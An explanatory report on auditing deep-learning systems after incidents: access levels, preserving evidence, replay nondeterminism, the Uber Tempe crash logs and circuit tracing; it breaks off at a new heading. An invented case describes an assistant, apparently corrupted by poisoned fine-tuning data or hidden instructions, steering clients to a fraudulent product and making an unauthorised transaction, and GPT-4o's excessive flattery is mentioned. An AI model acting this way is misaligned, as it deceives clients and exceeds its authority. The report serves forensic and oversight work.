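# Auditing deep-learning systems after the fact: cost, expertise and the limits of explanation

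## What an after-the-fact audit has to establish

An after-the-fact audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system investigates, following a decision or an incident, what the system did, why it did it and what caused that. For example, a bank customer may dispute a refused loan, or a company may discover that its software agent has moved a client's money without permission. Some researchers call this work AI forensics, though others use that name for applying AI in ordinary criminal investigations. The systems discussed here are deep networks, which compute their output through many layers of learned numerical operations. They are harder to audit than older software because an investigator can have every number inside the network and still be unable to tell the customer why the loan was refused.

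Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, separate retrospective audits, which evaluate a system's past behaviour, from prospective audits, which test it before deployment or on hypothetical cases. A tester before release can choose the inputs and try as many as the budget allows, whereas an investigator working after the fact has one event that nobody chose, in a system that may have changed since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), who reserve "auditing" for work before release, require in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that post-incident findings withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. Meeting that standard takes reproducible methods and a record of who handled the evidence, neither of which ordinary debugging requires.

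The event being audited can be a legal breach as well as an accident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of an AI incident, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), covers injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental and labour rights. An unlawfully refused loan could qualify, but the audit often has to establish whether the refusal was unlawful.

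### The same refusal by a tree and by a network

Suppose a lender uses a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests in which each branch ends in approval or refusal. Its five tests cover missed payments, length of credit history, the ratio of debt to income, income and the size of the loan. One applicant has missed no payments and has six years of credit history, so she reaches the debt test. Her debts come to 46 per cent of her income, above the limit of 40, so the lender refuses the loan. An investigator with the chart and her application form can retrace this decision in minutes and see that a ratio of 39 per cent would have sent her on to the income test.

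This tree meets a strict standard of transparency from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what "interpretable" means. The standard requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Each step of the tree also has a plain-language meaning. According to the essay, however, a very deep tree, or a simple formula with thousands of variables, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The contrast between this tree and a neural network is therefore one of size and labelling, and the word "tree" on a lender's paperwork does not guarantee that a person can follow the model.

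*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a deep network that the digital bank Nubank uses in one of its markets to make credit decisions for over 100 million customers. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of networks from the financial company Revolut, with 10 million to 1 billion learned numbers, for credit scoring and other tasks. The computation in nuFormer runs roughly as follows.

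Software first turns the customer's transactions into tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. In nuFormer, some tokens are pieces of the transaction's text description, and others represent whether money came in or went out, which of 21 size bands the amount falls in, and the month, day and weekday. A transaction takes 14 tokens on average and the network accepts 2,048, so it can process about 146 transactions at once. Each token becomes a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the larger version that Braithwaite and colleagues describe. The lists then pass through 24 layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, which are learned in training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The larger version has about 330 million weights. The numbers that the layers compute for this customer are the activations.

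In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the input as a⁽⁰⁾ = x, the computation of each layer l from the layer before it as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the output of the last layer as y = a⁽ᴸ⁾. A second, smaller network adds conventional inputs, such as average spending and credit-bureau scores, of which Nubank has 291. The result is a score for the risk that the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later. A lender can then apply a cut-off to the score.

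If this network refuses our applicant, an investigator who holds the weights can print every step of the calculation. For a full history, the lists that each layer passes to the next alone contain 24 × 2,048 × 1,024 activations, or about 50 million. One activation might be 0.83, with no label tying it to debt or income, and its effect on the score depends on the numbers around it. The investigator can therefore see every step, but no step is a reason in the way that "debts above 40 per cent of income" is.

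### What happened, what caused it and who is responsible

Even with the tree, the path shows what the system did but not why the lender set the limit at 40 per cent, whether the debt figure on the form was correct, or who is responsible if it was wrong. An audit therefore has to treat what the system did, what caused it and who is responsible as separate questions, because they require different evidence and some are harder to answer than others.

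Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, paired the questions investigators are likely to ask about an AI system with the traces that could answer them, and judged whether existing forensic techniques suffice for each pair. Existing techniques suffice for questions about what a system did, because logs, stored outputs and records of the tools it used are familiar kinds of evidence. They also suffice for questions about accountability, since the evidence consists of policies, design documents and test results. Investigators need new techniques to connect a system's action to the user input behind it, and to answer any question about how the model reaches its conclusions.

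Staeves and colleagues based this classification on their own judgement and checked their catalogue of traces against a single real case, the United States National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car. The case supports the point about accountability. Investigators examined both the developer's and the safety driver's responsibility, and most of the 30 AI-related items in the file concerned ordinary company matters such as hiring standards, the fatigue policy and the training of vehicle operators.

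*HANSARD* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents easier to investigate, uses a standard definition of cause: something is a cause if changing it, while certain other factors stay fixed, changes the outcome. For the refused loan, the investigator alters the debt figure, leaves the rest of the application alone and runs the model again. If the model now approves the loan, the debt figure was a cause. Raising the income figure might also lead to approval. Several causes can pass this test, which does not rank them. Even if the model can answer in words, the investigator cannot rely on asking it, because *HANSARD* treats a system's account of its own reasons as one more thing to explain rather than as testimony.

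Assigning responsibility is a further step after establishing what happened. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) observes that harm usually comes from a combination of human habits, a system failure and weak oversight. Someone must therefore choose which of these counts as "the" cause before any question of proof arises. In that study, participants preferred to assign causality and blame to the human rather than the AI, even when both had made the same decision. A jury or an insurer could therefore disagree about fault even if the audit's causal finding were technically perfect.

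### How strong an answer a dispute needs

Answers about cause vary in strength. The weakest is a behavioural pattern between inputs and outputs, such as applicants from one district being refused twice as often as others with similar finances. A tested cause is stronger, because someone changed a factor and saw the outcome change. An account of the internal mechanism goes further by identifying the computation inside the network that turned this input into this output.

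Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to explain why evidence for one kind of claim does not justify a stronger kind. The ladder's three rungs, from weakest to strongest, are association (does A go together with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?).

The worked example is a language model that declines harmful requests. Let y be whether the model declines a request, and let h be its activations at some layer, perhaps after a change of coordinates.

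- If h helps to predict y, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), then information about declining is present at that layer. The layer may still play no part in the decision, because something earlier in the network could be driving both.
- If an experimenter overwrites h with other values h̃ and the model declines more often, so that p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y), then the layer has an influence under the tested conditions. It does not follow that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism. Other pathways may have the same effect, and a change that is sufficient to alter behaviour need not involve anything that was necessary to the original behaviour.
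- For one recorded prompt on which the model wrongly complied, the counterfactual question is which change to h would have made it decline. An answer holds for that one run, and extending it to other prompts takes further assumptions about how the network is built.

The rungs do not match the strengths of answer exactly. Counterfactuals about inputs can be easy to test. If a network is frozen and involves no randomness, an auditor can change an applicant's income and run it again to see what it would have decided for that applicant, without knowing how the network works internally. Counterfactuals about internal parts are hard, and Joshi and colleagues consider guarantees of that kind exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

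Experts do blur these distinctions. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods justified. They graded the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use only out of habit, so the figure is weak evidence of how many findings are wrong. Still, it suggests that anyone who receives an expert report on "the circuit that caused the refusal" should ask which experiment showed that there was only one such circuit.

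Many disputes need only the weaker answers. A claim that a lender disadvantages a whole group starts from a pattern and may never require an account of the internal mechanism. An applicant who says the lender used the wrong income figure needs a tested cause, which means checking whether the correct figure would have changed the result. Two companies that disagree over whose component made an agent misbehave also need a tested cause. The mechanism matters most when the dispute is about the future, for example when a developer says it has removed a fault and a regulator wants to know whether the fault will return on untried inputs.

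Researchers disagree about that last case. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others think progress should be measured by success on well-chosen test tasks, with no need to recover the true internal structure. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative beyond that task only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. This seems right for promises about untested inputs, but it matters much less for a loan refused last March, where the input is known and the only question is what would have changed the answer.

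### What each investigator can reach

How strong an answer an investigator can give depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access covers the model's internals and training records, including its weights, training data and training configuration. Grey-box access covers the deployed system's logs and settings, but not the model itself. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and whatever else can be observed from outside. These levels are idealised, and a real investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the instructions given to the model.

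Their running example is an invented case in which a regulated financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant has standing instructions, a store of documents to consult, the customers' histories and a transaction tool with policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data (examples that someone planted in the model's later training), a corrupted document in the store, hostile instructions hidden in a text that the assistant processed, an update to the model, or a weak check on the transaction tool. In general, a model working as built can also produce a harmful result without any attack.

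| | Deploying firm | Model provider | Outside regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Evidence in hand | Logs, instructions, document store, customer histories, tool and policy-check records | The deployed weights, fine-tuning data and training configuration as well | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Finding | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering; the policy checks ran as configured | The steering traces back to poisoned fine-tuning examples | The harmful behaviour is systematic; its source could be the model or its inputs |
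| Confidence | Medium | High | Low |

The regulator has a behavioural pattern, which it found by testing a surrogate, a stand-in that imitates the original, because it had no access to the model itself. Its confidence is low for that reason and because it later learned that the provider had already updated the model. The firm got further by testing the document, which ruled it out as the sole cause. Only the provider could identify what did cause the failure, and nobody in the story explains the internal mechanism. The parties may not need that explanation to decide what went wrong and what to repair.

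The confidence ratings are part of the story and did not come from an experiment. The provider's "high" in particular looks generous, because it rests on training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training examples most shaped an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that such methods are often approximate in large models and difficult for others to reproduce. A firmer test would be to retrain the model without the poisoned examples and see whether the steering disappears. The provider's own product was also at fault, and the outsiders in this case depend on the provider for the most important evidence.

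Authors do not agree on the labels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "white-box" only for access to weights, activations and similar internals, and calls access to training data, code and documentation "outside-the-box". It concludes that both kinds allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Cen and Alur argue persuasively that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the auditor can attribute the results definitively to the system, the developer keeps its trade secrets, and the same test works on different models. They accept that black-box access cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. But their argument assumes that the auditor can query the system in question, which the provider may have changed since the incident, as it had in the adviser case.

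### Labour, computation and delay

For a model like Nubank's, the computation needed to repeat one decision is the smallest of the three parts of an audit's cost. Braithwaite and colleagues report that scoring more than 100 million customers takes about 5 hours on 60 A100 graphics processors, or roughly a hundredth of a second of one processor's time per customer. Repeating a single refusal therefore takes very little computation, provided that the investigator still has the same weights and the customer's data as they stood on the day, and some of that evidence disappears quickly. Testing whether something in the training data caused the refusal takes far more computation. One training run on the full set of 203 million records takes seven days on eight of the same processors, or 1,344 processor-hours, and an investigator who wants to retrain without some suspect records could need about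 that much for each suspicion.

Stronger answers take more work. Joshi and colleagues count interventions on a network's internals as costly evidence because they require many experiments, and people have to match the outputs to concepts a human can recognise. Cen and Alur point out that auditors have limited budgets and technical expertise.

The need to obtain access delays an audit. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no standard procedure for model providers to disclose evidence to outside investigators, so an investigator without the legal power to demand it depends on the provider's cooperation. In the adviser case, the regulator had only transcripts and the version names that others had reported to it, and could not check whether the model now on offer was the one that had advised the clients.

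## Preserving the evidence and rerunning the decision

Investigators of ordinary computers start with the evidence that will disappear soonest, so they copy a running machine's memory before its disk and the disk before the archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule, called the order of volatility, to AI systems. The table condenses their nine layers of evidence into six, with the shortest-lived at the top.

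| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can hold it | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and other working memory | Until the processor overwrites it, often within one request | Whoever runs the model, if they set up recording beforehand | The direct record of the computation |
| The assembled input | Until the request ends, unless someone logs it | The deploying firm or the provider | The ability to rerun the decision |
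| Logs of requests, answers and actions | As long as the retention policy allows | The deploying firm and the provider | The sequence of events |
| Document stores and an agent's saved memory | Until the next edit | Usually the deploying firm | What the model read on the day |
| Model versions | Until the provider deletes or withdraws them | The provider | The system that made the decision |
| Training data and records | Longest of all | The original developer | The means to test for poisoned data or trace a behaviour to its origin |

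The evidence in the first two rows is usually gone before anyone knows there is something to investigate, and almost no tools exist for recovering activations afterwards. The assembled input is easier to keep, because the software that sends it to the model can also log it. This input includes the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the software retrieved.

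A case in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* shows why the whole input matters. In May 2025, someone modified the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who had the users' questions and the right weights, but not the modified instructions, could not have reproduced the behavior.

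Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that, in their ordering, the provider keeps the evidence that lasts longest and often reveals most about the cause, while the party that first suffers the harm can at best reach the logs and documents. They base this on how the systems work, and nobody has yet tried their procedure on a body of real investigations. The weights in the row for model versions are durable as files, but a customer who reaches the model only through the provider's service can lose a version on the day the provider replaces it.

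Evidence that one party has deleted may survive with another. Staeves and colleagues note that any company involved in acquiring a dataset may still have the raw data, and that third parties may still have records they collected or bought of users' behaviour. Backups and version histories can show what a system looked like on a given date. Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which can help show how a behaviour developed.

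### How long developers keep the logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers store by default the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with timestamps and version identifiers. They should also keep a change log for each new version, covering both the model's training and the software around it.

Retention periods can be short. As of August 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If a bank's customer complains six weeks after a refusal, the provider may already have deleted its copy. The bank can keep its own copy of what it sent and received, but not records that exist only on the provider's side, such as the outputs of safety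 filters.

Developers have good reasons to delete logs, which take up storage and contain personal information. As a compromise, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes keeping logs for a default period that the developer extends when an incident needs further investigation, with longer storage from the start for riskier uses such as financial decisions. The European Union's AI Act sets its own logging duties for high-risk systems. A default period still works only if someone notices the problem in time, and in the invented case of the financial assistant, the steering toward a fraudulent product went on for several weeks.

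### Storing the computation or repeating it

A developer could in principle save the activations too, but the volume is enormous. Take a language model with 80 layers in which each layer passes on a list of 8,192 numbers for every token, at 2 bytes per number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token.

The activations for a million tokens therefore take up about 1.3 terabytes. The text itself takes up about 4 megabytes, at roughly four characters per token, so the activations are more than 300,000 times larger, even without counting the intermediate numbers that each layer computes.

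Nubank's credit model nuFormer is much smaller, but the bank scores far more cases. The activations for one full customer history take up about 100 megabytes at 2 bytes each, so scoring 100 million such customers once would produce about 10 petabytes. The tokens for one customer fit in a few kilobytes, and rerunning the model on them takes very little computation. The weights take up only 0.66 gigabytes at the same precision, and the bank needs one copy per model version.

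It is therefore far cheaper to keep the input and the model version and recompute the activations when someone asks for them. This works only if replay, which means running the same version again on the recorded input, reproduces the original computation.

### Why the same input can produce a different answer

Language models usually generate text with some deliberate randomness. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. To repeat the draw, an investigator needs the temperature and the random seed, the number from which the software generated its random choices. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same text.

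In practice, rerunning a model on the same input often does not reproduce the original output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to the way computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens if it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result.

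Thinking Machines Lab found that the main reason a repeated request can get a different answer is that the number of requests the server handles together varies. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and its software divides the sums differently for small and large batches because that is faster. This changes the order of addition, which can change the result. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, although no content passes from one user's request to another's. Engineers often blame the many parallel parts of a graphics processor, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

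To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available language model, at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The model chooses each token based on the text before it, so a tiny rounding difference that changes one token can lead to a different answer.

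The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which the order could vary. The hardest was attention, which combines information from different tokens. The standard software splits a long sum in this operation into a number of pieces that depends on the load, while the new version fixes the size of the pieces. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

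Deterministic software runs more slowly. In a separate test on one graphics processor with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise its code, so a smaller slowdown may be possible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, has since adopted the approach.

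For an audit, the provider must have switched on deterministic software before the incident. If it produced the disputed answer with standard software, replays on deterministic software will match one another but may not match the original. To reproduce the original exactly, the investigator would need to know how the server had batched the request, which depended on other customers' traffic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers. The effect is strongest in models that write out long reasoning before answering, because an early difference can alter more of the text that follows.

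Inexact replay matters less in some audits than in others. A credit model that outputs a score involves no random draw, and a rounding difference can reverse the decision only if the score is very close to the cut-off. If a language model's answer was recorded, an investigator can feed the recorded text back in instead of regenerating it, and compute the activations at each token. These should differ from the originals only by rounding. If the model assigns almost no probability to a recorded token, the investigator may have the wrong version of the model or an incomplete input.

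If the model's original output is missing, the investigator can run the same input many times and report how often the harmful output appears. This shows how the model tends to respond to that input, but does not prove how it responded on the day.

### When the model or its documents have changed

The problems so far arise even when the investigator still has the right model, which the regulator in the financial assistant's case did not have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may also retire a model, or route requests to different models without telling the customer. They propose "model version attestation", a timestamped record, verifiable by outsiders, that links an observed output to the model version, settings, documents and serving conditions that produced it.

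Existing methods can only partly establish which model produced a disputed answer. A provider can compute a cryptographic hash of the file containing its model's weights, a short code that comes out different if anyone alters the file. A matching hash later proves that the file is the same one the provider hashed, but not that this file produced the answer.

A change log helps narrow the search for a cause, but the investigator may still need the old versions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes might have combined to produce the flattery, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Testing that explanation means running the model with and without each change.

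A firm can save a dated copy of its document store, but a copy made after the incident may lack the passage that misled the model. Any web pages or online shop prices the model saw may also have changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends keeping what each tool returned and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The investigator can then give the model the recorded results instead of calling the tools again.

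### Rebuilding the Tempe crash from its logs

The investigation of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much investigators can learn from a good log without any account of the model's internals. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had recorded how it classified her and what path it predicted she would take. The table gives the sequence from the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first detection came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

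| Seconds before impact | Logged classification | Logged path prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling in the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling in the left lane |
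| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Understanding these entries requires knowing how the software worked, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The woman then counted as a new object with no known movement, and the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car.

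The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms. After the delay, avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

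The NTSB depended on Uber for most of this evidence. Uber supplied the trip data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor information, from which they built the timeline. The group responsible for the *Vehicle Automation Report* consisted of an NTSB investigator, an Uber executive and a Volvo adviser. Uber's figures for the car's motion agreed with separate recordings from the Volvo's control modules. Investigators had no separate record of the classifications to compare, because Volvo's collision-avoidance systems were switched off and had recorded nothing.

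Uber and Volvo each used simulation to test what might have prevented the death. Uber ran the crash's sensor data through software from September 2018 and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The test could not show which software change was responsible, because the new version differed in several ways, including keeping an object's history after reclassifying it, allowing for people crossing away from a crosswalk and no longer delaying braking. Volvo simulated how its own disabled system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

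The NTSB learned of the crash on 19 March 2018 and adopted its final report 20 months later, on 19 November 2019. The inquiry also covered the operator, Uber's safety culture and government oversight, so its length is a poor guide to how long the log analysis took. Uber resumed testing on public roads with altered software 11 months before the report.

The logs do not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle and then as an unknown object. The NTSB says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian and to predict her path because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This explains the wrong path better than the wrong classification. The NTSB also says the software could predict such a crossing for someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian, so it could evidently apply that label away from a crosswalk.

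The wrong label, "vehicle", might have come from the outline of a person beside a bicycle, from a lack of similar training examples or from something else in the sensor data. No one could tell which from a log of labels alone. An investigator with the original software could remove the bicycle from the recorded sensor data and rerun the software to see whether the label changes. They would have to trace the computation to find out how the software turned the recorded data into "vehicle".

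## Tracing the computation behind one output

Replaying a decision gives an investigator the activations, but these are millions of unlabeled numbers. Circuit tracing is a method for finding which of them led to a particular output, and by what route. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a version developed at Anthropic, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The researchers had white-box access, which outside investigators usually lack.

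One test prompt was the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. It could also have taken a shortcut, for instance because a similar sentence appeared in its training data. Both routes produce "Austin", so a log of the answer cannot show which one the model used.

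### Building a more readable copy

Claude is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention layers move information between token positions. Its other layers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process the information at each position with many neurons, each of which computes one activation.

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. An investigator therefore learns little from knowing that a certain neuron was active.

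To get round this, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Its units are features, patterns in the activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, such as "Texas". At each layer it computes

z = JumpReLU(W × x)

where x is the list of numbers arriving at the layer, W is a table of learned weights and z is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. From the features that remain, at this layer and earlier ones, the transcoder estimates what the original MLP would have produced. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate and also penalises the transcoder for having many features active at once. Without the penalty, researchers would have too many active features to read.

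The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Its normalised error is still about 22 per cent. A transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5 per cent. When the researchers replaced that model's MLPs with the transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because they had excluded prompts on which the original model's confidence exceeded 80 per cent.

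Matching the original half the time is not enough to explain one specific output. So for each prompt, the researchers record the transcoder's error at every layer and token and add it back. They also take the attention patterns from the original, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the copy reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two networks reach the output in the same way.

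### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers use the corrected copy to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and of their estimated influence on one another. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the candidate output tokens. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

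edge from s to t = activation of s × connection weight from s to t

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, which makes the word "Austin" more likely. The edge between the two features has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and no other node contributes, "say Austin" receives 3.2 in total. It becomes active if 3.2 is above its threshold.

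A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so software prunes it. The software ignores the sign of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" supplies 2 ÷ 3.2, or about 63 per cent, of the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" supplies 80 per cent of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.8 × 0.63, or about 0.5. If the matrix A holds all the rescaled edges and I is the identity matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is

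B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. By default it removes about nine nodes in ten, and the graph then explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues chose the cut-off by hand and call it arbitrary.

The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher reads examples of text that activate each feature, labels the feature, and groups features with similar roles into a supernode. One feature in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal aspect is irrelevant to this prompt, so the researcher puts the feature in the "Texas" supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods could produce all the groups they needed.

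In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "capital" leads to "say a capital". Both of these lead to "say Austin". The diagram describes the copy, so it is a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it in the original model by setting each supernode to a negative multiple of its usual activation, a stronger change than switching it off. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

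Lindsey and colleagues also took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed "Texas", and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for the state, because changing only that step produced the new state's capital. They had fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They put most weight on changes in the model's answer, because their technique guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on other features.

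The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, omits this shortcut and presents the model as combining facts rather than repeating a memorised answer. Such an omission could matter a great deal in court. If a lender's model had one route from high debt to refusal and another directly from the applicant's district to refusal, a report that described only the first would be accurate but misleading.

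### Where the trace runs out

The method works on the Dallas example but often fails on other prompts, and some of its weaknesses affect the kinds of output that lead to an audit.

The transcoder's errors appear in the graph as nodes with effects but no causes, and nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude refused a request, disguised with scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not find the source of the refusal. The errors probably arose because the transcoder had seen little such text in training. Incidents often begin with unusual inputs, so investigators could meet this problem more often than researchers do.

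Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different gap. When asked in a multiple-choice question which year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to tokens following "(B)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns. With further manual work, the researchers found three features that mark a correct answer, but much of the mechanism remained a guess. The same problem might arise when a model has to choose "approve" or "refuse" from a list of options.

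Attribution graphs also show only active features, whereas investigators often need to know why a safeguard stayed inactive during an incident. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model knows nothing else about the person, the "can't answer" features can still be suppressed, and the model makes something up. To explain such an error, an investigator has to find the relevant feature among tens of millions that were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues did this by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". An investigator using this method needs some idea of which prompts to compare.

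Each graph explains one output token. "Austin" is a single token, so one graph covers the whole answer. Most answers are longer, and their causes can lie far back in the text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet, and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began writing that line. When the researchers suppressed them there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

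### Hours of work on a few words

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to pin down and that even the successes reveal only a small fraction of what the model does. An investigator has to explain a particular output and cannot switch to another prompt, as a researcher can. If the same rate held, the trace would fail about three times out of four.

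When the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Tests like the one that produced "Sacramento" can take longer. Anthropic gives general readers a similar figure of a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. These are informal estimates by the people who built the tools and used them daily, so an auditor new to the interface would presumably be slower.

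Each model also needs its own transcoder, which takes a lot of computation to train, before anyone can draw the first graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one takes about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for a model with 9 billion. The larger figure is nearly three times the processor-hours of a full training run of Nubank's credit model, which used an older type of processor. The developer can reuse the transcoder for every later prompt, but might have to train it again after a substantial update to the model.

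### Automating the labels

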